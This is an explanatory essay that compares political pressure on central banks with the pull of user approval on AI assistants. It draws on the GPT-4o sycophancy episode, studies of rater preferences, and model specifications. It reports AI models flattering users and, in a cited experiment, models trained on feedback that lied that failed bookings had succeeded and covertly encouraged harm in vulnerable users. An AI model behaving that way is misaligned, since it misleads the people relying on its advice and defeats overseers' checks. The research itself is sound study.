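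Binder also found that pressure goes with higher and more persistent inflation. This fits the theory, but inflation could also be causing the pressure. Central banks raise rates when inflation is high, and politicians complain when rates go up, so inflation and pressure would appear together even if banks ignored the complaints.

To avoid this problem, *Political Pressure on the Fed* (Drechsel, 2026) starts from a case where the motive is unusually well documented. Drechsel went through the daily schedules of American presidents from 1933 to 2016 and found more than 800 meetings, calls and other contacts with Fed officials. They lasted 53 minutes on average, and 92% were with the Fed's chair. Richard Nixon had 160 and Bill Clinton had 6. A meeting isn't necessarily pressure, since a president may just want advice about a recession.

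Nixon probably did pressure the Fed in late 1971. He blamed his 1960 election loss on that year's weak economy and tight money. As he prepared to run again in 1972, he met Arthur Burns, the Fed's chairman and an old friend, 17 times in each of the last two quarters of 1971. Burns wrote in his diary that the president would "do anything to be reelected", and recorded a stern letter urging him to expand the money supply. Nixon understood how slowly monetary policy works. In February 1972 he told Burns that he didn't care what the Fed did in April, but that what it did before then could hurt them in November.

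Burns's diary contains no admission that he gave in, but Drechsel cites an estimate that in the last quarter of 1971 the Fed eased by over 1.5 percentage points more than economic conditions warranted. Burns's colleagues seem to have noticed. From his appointment until the election, they cast 22 dissenting votes, 20 of them for tighter policy. Between the election and Nixon's resignation, they cast 17, 12 of them for easier policy.

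Not everyone blames Nixon. The economist Robert Hetzel argued in 1998 that Burns attributed inflation to causes such as trade union power rather than monetary policy. If so, Burns was partly mistaken rather than weak, and Romer and Romer consider mistaken beliefs the more common problem. But Hetzel wrote before Burns's diary became public, and a mistaken theory of inflation doesn't easily explain why Burns eased so much at that particular time.

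Drechsel then builds a statistical model of how contacts with the Fed, interest rates, prices, output and government finances move together from quarter to quarter. Pressure cannot be observed directly, so he defines it as an event that increases contacts, lowers interest rates and raises prices. He also requires these events to account for most of the jump in contacts in late 1971. With this definition, ten extra contacts in one quarter lower interest rates by about one percentage point and raise the price level by about 4% after several years.

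Nixon and Burns had 34 contacts in six months. Half that pressure is 17 contacts, or 1.7 times the standard dose, and 1.7 × 4% is 6.8%. This calculation produces Drechsel's headline result that half of Nixon's pressure for six months makes prices about 7% higher a decade later. That is about 0.7% a year, which is a lot for a few months of meetings but a small part of the inflation of the 1970s, as American prices doubled between 1971 and 1981. Drechsel finds no clear gain in output or employment, so the president gets little in return.

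The estimate has two weaknesses. First, Drechsel's definition assumes that prices rise in the first two quarters, so the model can only estimate how large and lasting the rise is. Second, the results are imprecise. The range with a 68% chance of containing the true effect, according to the model, is entirely above zero at several points in time, but economists in other fields would often ask for 90% or 95%. Drechsel does test some alternatives. Adding Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Fed in the 1960s gives similar results. Leaving out the contacts and using any inflationary event in 1971, such as the end of the fixed exchange rate system, gives only a brief rise in prices.

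A 4% rise in prices is also surprisingly large for a one-point cut in interest rates. Enzinger and colleagues calculated a simple average of only about 0.75% for a change of the same size. Drechsel argues that the effect is larger because people can see the pressure. Newspapers report that the president is pressuring the Fed, the public expects more inflation, and firms and workers set prices and wages accordingly. This explanation doesn't carry over well to AI assistants, because users can't see how much weight a developer gave to their ratings.

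Counting a president's contacts with the Fed chair misses pressure that takes other forms. According to the chair's calendars, Donald Trump had only nine contacts with the chair in his first term, but he also criticized the Fed on Twitter.

### When politicians choose the governor

Bolhuis and colleagues provide the best recent evidence on interference in practice. They collected 132 changes of governor between 2000 and 2024 and read the news coverage to decide which were political. A change counted as political if, for example, the government had forced out the old governor over policy or picked an ally as the new one. They classified 50 as political, 45 in emerging markets and 5 in advanced economies.

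They then compared countries that had just announced a political change with countries that had no recent change. After a political change, interest rates fell, and both inflation and expected inflation rose. After a routine change, interest rates changed little. Professional forecasters also expected political appointees to resist inflation less. For each extra percentage point of expected inflation, they expected a routine governor to set interest rates 0.73 points higher and a political one only 0.49 points higher.

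Bolhuis and colleagues found that economic growth picked up for a while, whereas Drechsel did not. If they are right, a politician who wants a boom before an election may get one, and so has more reason to interfere than Drechsel's results suggest.

The effect on inflation expectations depended largely on who became governor. Bolhuis and colleagues call a governor unorthodox if, for instance, the governor prefers unconventional tools or is willing to help finance the government. Long-term inflation expectations rose by between half a point and one point over two years when a political change brought in an unorthodox governor, and stayed about the same when it brought in an orthodox one. But only 18 of the 50 political changes produced an unorthodox governor, and the researchers classified governors using news from their whole terms. A governor who let inflation rise might have been labeled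 unorthodox for that reason, which would exaggerate the difference.

### Which protection does the work?

Together, these studies make it likely that political interference raises inflation and that independence, when politicians respect it, lowers inflation. They provide much less evidence about the separate effects of a mandate, delegation, tenure or transparency.

One reason is that economists build the indices by combining several provisions into one score. Suppose one country gives its governor an eight-year term but lets the government borrow freely from the central bank, while another forbids the borrowing but lets the president dismiss the governor at will. Both might score 0.5. If inflation is lower in countries that score 0.8, we still don't know which provision to copy. Studying reforms has the same problem, because a new central bank law often changes the governor's term, the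 bank's objective and the rules on lending at once.

When researchers have tried to separate the components of central bank independence, they have found that officials' tenure matters less than other components. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* concludes that limits on financing the government's deficit account for the results in the studies it reviews, while measures of how well the law insulates the bank's board have a negligible effect. De Haan and Kooi found in 1997 that freedom to choose policy tools predicted inflation better than officials' personal autonomy did.

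This need not conflict with the evidence on political changes of governor, because Bolhuis and colleagues were not testing legal tenure. Some of their political changes came at the normal end of a term, when the government chose an ally, and a fixed term does not stop a government from appointing a bad governor.

An AI developer therefore can't use evidence for the whole package to justify one part of it. Publishing a model specification, for example, may make an assistant more honest, but low inflation in countries with independent central banks is not evidence that it will. The developer would need separate evidence for the specification, for an independent judge of answers, and for anything else it adopted.

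The result on deficit financing suggests an idea worth testing. A ban on lending to the government removes the transaction that politicians would most like to demand, so the governor doesn't need the courage to refuse it. The nearest equivalent for an assistant might be to keep users' ratings out of the training reward altogether, instead of rewarding high ratings and then telling the assistant to resist their influence. The comparison is imperfect because an auditor can check whether a central bank has lent money to the government, whereas approval can get into training by less obvious routes, such as paid raters who also prefer agreement. Something like the seesaw effect could also occur if a developer stopped training on ratings but relied on them more when choosing which version to release.

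Developers have one big advantage over economists, who can't rerun the 1970s with a different Fed chairman. A developer can train two copies of the same model, change one protection in one copy, and compare their answers within weeks. But developers have no agreed measure of honest advice like the inflation rate that governments publish every month, so they have to construct one.

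## How far does training on user approval erode honest advice?

Researchers have counted different things as sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists those used in earlier studies: agreeing with false claims, endorsing what a user did in a quarrel, supporting the user's existing political views, or failing to question how the user framed a problem. Comparing percentages across these studies therefore makes little sense. User approval does push assistants towards agreement, though how strongly is less clear. Raters reward flattery less than people often assume, and some of the pressure to agree arises where nobody is rating anything.

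### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it praised almost anything. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, highlighted a Reddit user who had proposed selling excrement on a stick as a gag gift. The model called the idea genius and, by the user's account, recommended investing $30,000 in it. OpenAI described more serious behaviour, such as fuelling users' anger and urging them to act on impulse.

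OpenAI's update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. One change rewarded the model for thumbs-up ratings from ChatGPT users and penalized it for thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Some invented numbers show how this could happen without anyone deciding to reward flattery. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 6 points and a flattering one 5, while users' ratings give the honest answer 4 and the flattering one 7. If ratings make up 10% of the reward, the honest answer wins 5.8 to 5.2. If they make up 30%, the flattering answer wins 5.6 to 5.4. The main signal still scores the honest answer one point higher, but it now has too little weight to offset the flattering answer's three-point lead in users'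 ratings.

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release. The model generally did well on offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they complained mostly about tone and style. OpenAI weighed their concerns against the favourable results and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April the problem was obvious. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

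User approval was part of the training reward and was then also used as evidence that the training had worked. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-up ratings will tend to do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its advice has improved. A government would make the same mistake if it pressed its central bank for a rate cut and then judged the cut by an opinion poll the next morning. The expert testers helped because they judged something other than popularity.

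The episode is weaker evidence about the ratings themselves, because OpenAI changed several things at once and said only that each "may have played a part". In its earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The ratings could therefore have been the cause, but this explanation doesn't separate their effect from that of the other changes. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought including thumbs-up data at all was risky, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

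### Do raters reward flattery?

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people prefer answers that agree with them, and models learn to supply such answers. Much of the early evidence came from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023). They found sycophancy in all five assistants they studied. They also found that people tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs in a collection of human comparisons published by Anthropic. When they optimized Claude 2 harder against a preference model, some forms of sycophancy increased.

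But users are often right, so a preference for answers that match their beliefs is not necessarily a preference for flattery. Himaghna Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta separated the two in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, published in October 2026. They took 41,783 conversations from three collections of human comparisons, keeping only those in which the user made at least one claim. An AI grader then judged whether each claim was valid and rated each answer on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the user to explicitly agreeing.

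The main measure is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. In the Anthropic collection these shares were 35.5% and 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. In the remaining 39.6%, the two answers were equally agreeable.

| | Anthropic HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
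| Who chose between the answers | Crowdworkers playing the user | Users of a public website | Annotators in five countries |
| Agreeability gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Agreeability gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Agreeability gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Extra unwarranted agreement in preferred answers | +2.3 | +2.0 | +0.1 |
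| Extra needless contradiction in preferred answers | −2.5 | −4.1 | −0.7 |

People had only a modest preference for agreeable answers. In the Anthropic and Chatbot Arena data, they chose the more agreeable of two answers about 59% of the time, and in Community Alignment about 52%. Much of this preference was justified, since people favoured agreement with true factual claims. Preferred answers were only slightly more likely than rejected ones to agree with a user who needed correcting. They were also less likely to contradict a user who was right, and in Chatbot Arena this second difference was larger. Part of the apparent preference for flattery is therefore a reasonable dislike of being corrected when right.

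This weakens the claim that raters simply teach models to flatter, but doesn't refute it. A model can learn to favor agreement even from raters who usually choose the correct answer. Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair agreeing with the user and the other disagreeing. In 80 pairs the user is right, and the raters choose agreement in 70 of them. In the other 20 the user is wrong, and the raters choose disagreement in 12. The raters have chosen correctly in 82 pairs, but they have also chosen the agreeable answer in 78. A reward model that can't tell which users were right will learn to favor agreement. Training can also turn a small bias in a reward model into a larger one in the assistant.

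The result also depends heavily on who is judging. On invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was +23.4 in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions, and −2.3 in Community Alignment, a collection built with recruited annotators to study differences in values. The type of rater may not explain the whole contrast, because the collections differ in other ways, including the questions and the models that answered them. But of the three groups, Chatbot Arena's voters most resemble the people who press thumbs-up in ChatGPT, and honest advice risks losing the most approval when a user asks about her own quarrel.

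Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined the comparisons but did not train a model on them, so none of these figures show how much sycophancy each collection would produce. The figures also depend on the choice of AI grader. The one they used agreed with the majority of human labellers on 92% of 299 test cases, but other AI graders often disagreed with it. Given the same answers, one grader flagged 42% as unwarranted agreement and another flagged 31%. By every grader's ratings, though, people on average preferred the more agreeable answer in every collection.

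### When the advice is about the user

Experiments on personal advice give a better idea of what users reward. Myra Cheng and colleagues published the final version of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* in *Science* in March 2026. In one experiment, 800 people each discussed a real quarrel from their past with a chatbot over eight rounds. Half got a chatbot that endorsed what they had done, and half got one that didn't.

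People trusted the endorsing chatbot more, rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, and said they were 13% more likely to come back to it. In two further experiments, where people imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel, its quality ratings were 9% to 15% higher. An assistant loses roughly that much approval by telling someone they behaved badly. The difference isn't enormous, but a developer comparing two versions of an assistant over millions of conversations would easily detect it.

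The effect on people's judgement was larger. After talking to the endorsing chatbot, people rated how right they had been about one point higher on a seven-point scale, an increase of 25%. Their willingness to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship fell by 10%. In letters to the other person, 50% of those who had received flattering advice apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. Many described the flattering chatbot as objective, fair or honest.

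A friendly tone made no significant difference to these effects on judgement, which supports the narrower definition of sycophancy that leaves warmth out. But Cheng and colleagues compared the flattering chatbot only with a critical one, because people tended to read neutral answers as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from the critical chatbot making people more contrite, rather than from the flattering one making them less so.

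Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 ordinary AI models on requests for advice. The paper's headline claim, that models endorse users' actions 49% more often than people do, makes the difference sound smaller than it was. According to The Decoder, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rates were 38 to 55 percentage points higher. The average model endorsed the action in roughly 87% of the answers that took a side, but most answers took no side, and the researchers left those out.

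Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths showed in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that flattery by well-chosen examples works on real people too. They asked 557 people to work out a hidden rule about sets of three numbers, starting from 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but most people first guess something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. In each of three rounds, participants told a chatbot their guess and how sure they were, and the chatbot showed them another set that obeyed the rule.

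When the sets of numbers came from a random list, 29.5% of people found the rule. Only 5.9% did when the sets came from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with no special instructions about which to choose. The ordinary model's results closely matched those of a version that Batista and Griffiths had told to confirm people's guesses, for example by showing 8, 10, 12 to someone who suspected "up by two". Every set was a true example of the rule. People's confidence rose by about 5 points out of 100 with the ordinary model, even though few of them found the rule, while random sets lowered confidence by 57 points.

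The woman planning a coffee shop could have the same experience. If she says her street is a good location, an assistant might describe three successful cafés on similar streets. All three could be real, but she would become more confident in her plan without learning anything about her own chances.

The experiment was a five-minute puzzle with nothing at stake, and it doesn't show that training on approval caused the behaviour. Batista and Griffiths list other possible causes, including that the model may treat a user's guess as a request for supporting examples. But the experiment shows why checking an assistant's statements for errors is not enough to establish that its advice is honest.

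### Training directly on users' reactions

Meta's experiment with heart reactions is a rare public case of a company training an assistant on what its own users liked. Han and colleagues trained three versions that differed only in the weight given to hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three. In live tests, the version with a heart weight of 0.1 received 9.7% more hearts than the version with a weight of 0, about a third of the gain at the highest weight.

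When Han and colleagues gave weight to users' heart reactions in training, the assistant's scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Helpfulness fell slightly at the lower weight and more at the higher one. The assistant's tone became more positive and bubbly, and when hearts were weighted too heavily, it began ending its messages with "Bye! Sending Love!" because users often give hearts at the end of a conversation. This is a fairly harmless form of flattery, and the researchers did not measure whether the assistant agreed with more false claims. But the experiment shows that a fairly small weight on approval can visibly change an assistant, and that the change depends on what earns the reaction.

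Han and colleagues also found that their heart-predicting model could forecast how many hearts each of ten earlier versions of the assistant would receive. They suggest using such forecasts, together with checks on factual accuracy and safety, to block releases that users would like less. This practice might block a more candid version before any user had tried it.

Training on user approval can in principle produce much worse behaviour. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Simulated users disliked hearing about errors, so the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users talked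 about temptations such as drugs or theft, and the assistant learned to encourage them. It behaved well at first, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users reward harmful encouragement, and described those users in ways that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The assistant learned to recognize these users and give them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy did not change. An average over all users would have made the assistant look honest, even though the users who most needed honest advice weren't getting it.

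Obvious remedies worked only partly. The assistant kept encouraging harmful behaviour even when up to 75% of its training data came from datasets meant to teach safety, though this data improved its test scores. Using a second AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but it began to talk users out of travelling instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

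The results from Williams and colleagues show that training on user approval can produce manipulation if some users reward it. They don't measure how often real assistants manipulate people, because the researchers built their simulated users to reward bad behaviour. The researchers also point out a difference between users and paid raters that matters for any remedy. An assistant may have a great deal of information about a user, but it usually has none about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only what pleases raters in general.

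### Grading rules that reward agreement

Removing users and raters from training would not remove all the pressure to agree. Developers can have another AI model grade answers against a written list of criteria, called a rubric, and the rubric itself may favour agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this with values that sound benign. From a catalogue of about 3,600, they picked 20, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic answers. They asked Anthropic's Claude Opus to write a rubric for each, without mentioning sycophancy.

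The supportiveness rubric had the judge reward answers to users that "validate their views". The social harmony rubric favoured answers that avoided contentious corrections, even when the user was factually wrong. For each value, the researchers also prepared a rubric that rewarded its opposite. They trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, on the different rubrics.

After 1,000 steps of training, the copies trained on the 20 benign-sounding rubrics agreed with users inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for the copies trained on the opposite rubrics, a difference of 2.95 percentage points. The difference was 0.3 points after 10 steps and 1.7 after 500, so it was still growing when training stopped. Supportiveness produced the largest effect, about 6 points.

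The researchers chose these values because they expected them to cause sycophancy. Among 20 values picked at random, some increased it and others reduced it. The experiment therefore can't show how often real rubrics cause sycophancy, and a much larger model might respond differently. But it does show that a developer who is only trying to make an assistant kind can teach it to agree, even without user ratings or a human judge.

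### What the assistant knows about the user

Pressure can also arise after training, when an assistant receives information about the user. Many assistants now keep notes on their users or draw on earlier conversations. To measure the effect of such information, Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages in the voices of invented users, each containing a claim that an assistant should not simply endorse. They sent the messages to 14 models, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message.

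The user's profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average, with increases in all 14 models. A profile of somebody else had no detectable effect, so the extra text alone did not explain the increase. Earlier conversations with a user, even a different user, raised the rate by about 2 points. A long series of unrelated mathematics, science and coding questions lowered it by 1.45 points. The profile had less effect when long conversations separated it from the message.

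These invented users state their tastes more plainly than real people do, so the effect in ordinary use is probably smaller. OpenAI saw memory make GPT-4o's sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so generally.

Keeping ratings out of the training reward, the nearest equivalent to a ban on central bank lending to the government, would not close this route. Withholding a user's profile from the model when a question calls for a straight answer might close it, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest something similar. A developer can do this, whereas nobody could have kept Arthur Burns from knowing what Richard Nixon wanted. But some facts in a profile matter to the advice, such as how much the woman with the coffee shop has in savings.

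### How sycophantic are recent models?

The next table compares models on the same tests. It gives the share of answers that agreed inappropriately when the assistant had no profile, first for users who seemed closed to criticism and then for users who seemed open to it. The last column gives the average change across all users, in percentage points, after the researchers added a profile.

| Model | Users closed to criticism | Users open to criticism | Change with a profile |
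|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.9% | 36.3% | +2 |
| Grok-4 | 65.9% | 22.7% | +5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.3% | 19.7% | +18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4% | 12.5% | +9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.3% | 2.0% | +3 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 0.1% | 0.3% | Less than 1 |

Across all 14 models, the average rate was 34.2% with users who were closed to criticism and 14.0% with users who invited it. This looks like pandering rather than ignorance, because ignorance would not depend on how open the user was. It also means the models are least likely to correct the users who most need it.

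The differences between models are far larger than the effect of any rubric or profile. GPT-5.2 did much better than GPT-4o, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers have since released newer models, but these results show that a commercial assistant need not be very sycophantic, even though its users like agreement. The developer's response to this pressure seems to matter more than whether the pressure exists.

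A score close to zero does not prove that a model gives honest advice. None of the messages contained a valid claim, so the test could not penalize needless contradiction. Real conversations are also longer and messier than single test messages. In May 2026, Willison quoted Anthropic's own study of people who had asked Claude for personal guidance. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to check whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

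On both subjects, users can seldom find out whether the advice was right, and Maskin and Tirole's model predicts the most pandering under that condition. Flattery is also harder to define on questions of faith, so the figure for spirituality is probably the less reliable of the two.

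## Can a written mandate protect honest advice?

OpenAI's model specification, its published document on how its assistant should behave, already had a rule against sycophancy when the company released the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow such documents, gives the update as an example of a model not following its specification. A specification is the nearest thing an assistant has to a central bank's mandate, but central bank mandates usually contain provisions that OpenAI's rule lacked.

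### What a mandate does for a central bank

A mandate gives officials a public reason to refuse. A governor under pressure to cut interest rates can tell the finance minister that the law requires low inflation, which is easier than saying the idea is bad. The mandate also gives everyone else a way to judge the governor.

New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989 made stable prices the bank's main task and required the finance minister and the governor to sign a public agreement setting a numerical inflation target. The first agreement, in March 1990, set a target of between 0% and 2% and listed events, such as a change in sales tax, that would excuse missing it. The minister could have a governor removed for poor performance. The government could also make the bank pursue a different goal, but only through a published order lasting up to a year. In practice the agreement was less strict than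 its terms suggested. Inflation went above the range in the mid-1990s, but the governor, Don Brash, kept his job, and after the 1996 election a new government widened the range to between 0% and 3%.

The British government sets the Bank of England an inflation target of 2%. If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target, the governor must write an open letter to the finance minister explaining why, what the Bank is doing about it, and when inflation should be back on target. A letter is a mild penalty, but nobody has to argue about whether the governor owes one. Mervyn King wrote the first in April 2007, when inflation reached 3.1%.

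Congress put no number on either of the Fed's two aims, maximum employment and stable prices, so the Fed partly decides what counts as meeting them. It chose a 2% inflation target in 2012, and in 2020 it decided that inflation could run above 2% for a while. At a Senate hearing in April 2026, Kevin Warsh favoured a strict 2% target but wanted to reassess how the Fed measures inflation, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Kevin Warsh’s Confirmation Hearing Revealed About the Future of the Fed* (2026).

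Debelle and Fischer's *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be* distinguishes goal independence, the freedom to choose the aims of policy, from instrument independence, the freedom to choose only the means. New Zealand's central bank had instrument independence but not goal independence. A bank ordered to make the money supply grow at a given rate would have neither, except in some technical decisions.

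Debelle and Fischer thought a central bank could have too much freedom. By their estimates, Germany lost output worth about 3.6% of GDP for each percentage point the Bundesbank took off inflation in the early 1980s, compared with 1.8% in the United States. The Bundesbank was famous for its independence and credibility, which should have made the loss smaller. They concluded that a bank isolated from politics should not decide alone how much recession a country will accept in return for steadier prices.

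### The user chooses the goal

The same division would suit an AI assistant. The user chooses her goal, and the assistant is free to judge whether her plan will achieve it. If the woman with the coffee shop wants an income, an honest assistant tells her that the plan fails, because the shop would lose money every month. If she has always wanted to run a café and would happily spend her savings on nineteen months of it, the same plan succeeds, though the shop would lose just as much money. An assistant that kept urging her to save for retirement would then be overstepping.

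She can also choose how blunt the assistant should be, much as Debelle and Fischer want elected politicians to have a say in how painful monetary policy gets. But if she says "just tell me it's a good plan", she is trying to set the instrument as well as the goal.

The comparison with central banks fails on timing. A parliament usually sets an inflation target long before a minister calls the governor to complain. With an AI assistant, the same person sets the goal and applies the pressure, often in the same message. Suppose a user learns that her plan would lose money and replies that she never cared about money. The assistant often can't tell whether she means it or is avoiding bad news. It can accept the new goal and change its judgment of the plan, as long as it doesn't change the loss figures.

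### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells its assistant not to change its stance solely to agree with the user, not to be "a sponge that doles out praise", and not to tell white lies. In one example, a user who has cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive them. The assistant may sympathize and suggest next steps, but it may not say she definitely will.

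OpenAI also counts it as lying to deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding. In another example, a user who is quitting tomorrow asks for a resignation letter, and the assistant knows from earlier conversations that they are saving for a home. Before writing anything, the assistant should mention that quitting conflicts with that goal, then respect the user's decision.

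OpenAI's Model Spec forbids the assistant to pursue revenue for the company. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the section containing this rule as a commitment not to optimize for "non-beneficial time-on-site". OpenAI has since revised the Spec, and its *Model Release Notes* list an August 2026 change to clarify how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises.

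OpenAI's Model Spec assigns its rules to five levels of authority, and the bans on lying and sycophancy are on the second-lowest. A user can switch them off with an explicit instruction, but not by hinting or showing displeasure. OpenAI requires the instruction to be explicit so that the change is visible, which resembles the published order in New Zealand.

But businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can switch these rules off as well, and their customers may not see the instruction, whereas New Zealand's government had to override its central bank in public. In one of the Spec's examples, a company tells a chatbot called Fred not to admit that it runs on GPT-4, and OpenAI treats Fred's evasive answer as correct. A firm selling espresso machines could presumably tell its assistant to encourage everyone who wants to open a café. OpenAI's usage policies forbid some kinds of deception,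 but they protect customers only if OpenAI finds out about it.

Anthropic relies more on judgement. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company was moving away from training Claude to follow a simple list of rules. Anthropic announced the new document, which it calls a constitution, and said its central aim was for Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent". The constitution sets "high standards of honesty" and discusses how Claude should weigh competing values.

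Economists have faced a similar choice. Debelle and Fischer explain that Barro and Gordon's model was originally an argument for binding monetary policy by a rule, which technicians could carry out without independence. Rogoff instead proposed appointing someone who dislikes inflation and leaving the decisions to them. OpenAI's document is closer to a rule and Anthropic's to an appointment, though each has elements of both.

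Good character works better in unforeseen situations, but it is harder to check. Readers can usually agree on whether an answer contains a white lie, but may never agree on whether it was wise. Relying on judgement has not obviously made Claude more sycophantic, since Claude 4.6 Opus did better than GPT-5.2 in the tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, although the two models differ in much besides their documents.

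### How the text reaches the model

A central banker can read the mandate, but an AI developer has to turn its text into training. The first draft of OpenAI's *Large Language Model Spec* (2024) was meant as guidelines for researchers and paid raters producing data for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), so it would influence the assistant through their choices. OpenAI was also working on ways for models to learn from the text directly.

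Anthropic trained Claude on its document before publishing it. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) recounts how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long description of its values that was not in its standing instructions. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had trained Claude on this description.

In either case, the text is only one influence on the model during training. In its first account of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it starts from the principles in the Model Spec and uses signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models how to apply them. This is like giving a central bank governor a mandate for stable prices and then using opinion polls to teach the governor what "stable" means. If users rate flattery highly, the model may learn to interpret the principles as allowing it.

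OpenAI also says its models fall short of the Spec because training can lag behind changes to the text and can't cover every situation, and because a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. When OpenAI finds that training has taught a model something inconsistent with the Spec, it changes either the behaviour or the Spec. New Zealand's government likewise changed the rule when it widened the inflation range. That may be sensible if the rule was a bad one, but it also removes the rule that was broken.

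A public reason to refuse is of little use to an assistant that training has already changed, but it is more useful to the developer's employees. The expert testers who had doubts about GPT-4o could have pointed to the rule against sycophancy, but without a test for sycophancy they had no figure to compare with the favourable user ratings.

### Do models follow their specifications?

Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations covering 225 points in the Spec. Each conversation came with a note on what following the Spec would mean in that case. GPT-5 Thinking graded every answer five times from 1 to 7, and an answer passed if its median grade was 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, o3 80%, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Guo and Wolfe list honesty and transparency among the areas that improved.

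The improvement since GPT-4o is too large to be luck, although Guo and Wolfe note that the older models were trained before OpenAI wrote some of the rules. The test is much weaker evidence about any single rule, because it has fewer than three conversations for each. The conversations are also simple and everyday, with no trick questions. A respectable overall score can hide a serious failure, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy.

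Chan therefore argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers should report results for each behaviour separately, both before release and in real use. Anthropic's check for sycophancy in personal guidance is close to what Chan proposes. Chan also sees a risk that a developer that has to show how well its models follow the specification may make the text vaguer or leave out whatever is hardest to achieve.

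### Advice has no price index

Government statisticians outside the Fed calculate inflation by methods they publish in advance. People can still argue about the index, as Warsh does, but the two main American measures usually differ by only a few tenths of a percentage point. Measures of honest advice disagree far more, because somebody has to judge whether each claim a user makes is valid. A developer that promised to keep unwarranted agreement below 35% could meet that target according to one of the AI graders that Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared and miss it according to another.

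One part of honesty can be measured without knowing who is right. OpenAI's Spec says that the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. An evaluator could test this by asking 1,000 questions twice, with a different opinion from the user each time, and counting how often the assistant's verdict changes. If it changes in 80 pairs, the rate is 8%.

An assistant that called every business plan terrible would get a perfect score of zero on this test. The test would therefore need a companion test that uses questions with settled answers, where the user is right half the time. An assistant that always agreed or always disagreed would get half of those questions wrong.

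### Supportive or accurate?

Officials can more easily yield to political pressure when their mandate has two aims. A Fed official who wanted to please the president before an election could defend a rate cut as support for employment, and outsiders would struggle to prove otherwise. New Zealand's single aim made such a move harder to justify. Similarly, an assistant told to be both supportive and accurate can flatter people and still satisfy half of its instructions. The supportiveness rubric in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment had this effect.

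A specification therefore needs a rule for which aim takes priority when two conflict. OpenAI concedes that "Be honest" is "not a complete decision procedure", and it explicitly settles one common conflict, between honesty and politeness. The assistant should be polite but should not tell white lies.

This conflict is easier for an assistant to manage than for the Fed, which has mainly one interest rate to pursue both aims. An assistant can choose what to say separately from how to say it, so its content can be accurate and its tone supportive. In one of the Spec's examples, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku about eating a McRib in a hotel room. The good answer praises the haiku's mood and also mentions that it doesn't follow the traditional syllable pattern, while the bad answer contains only the praise.

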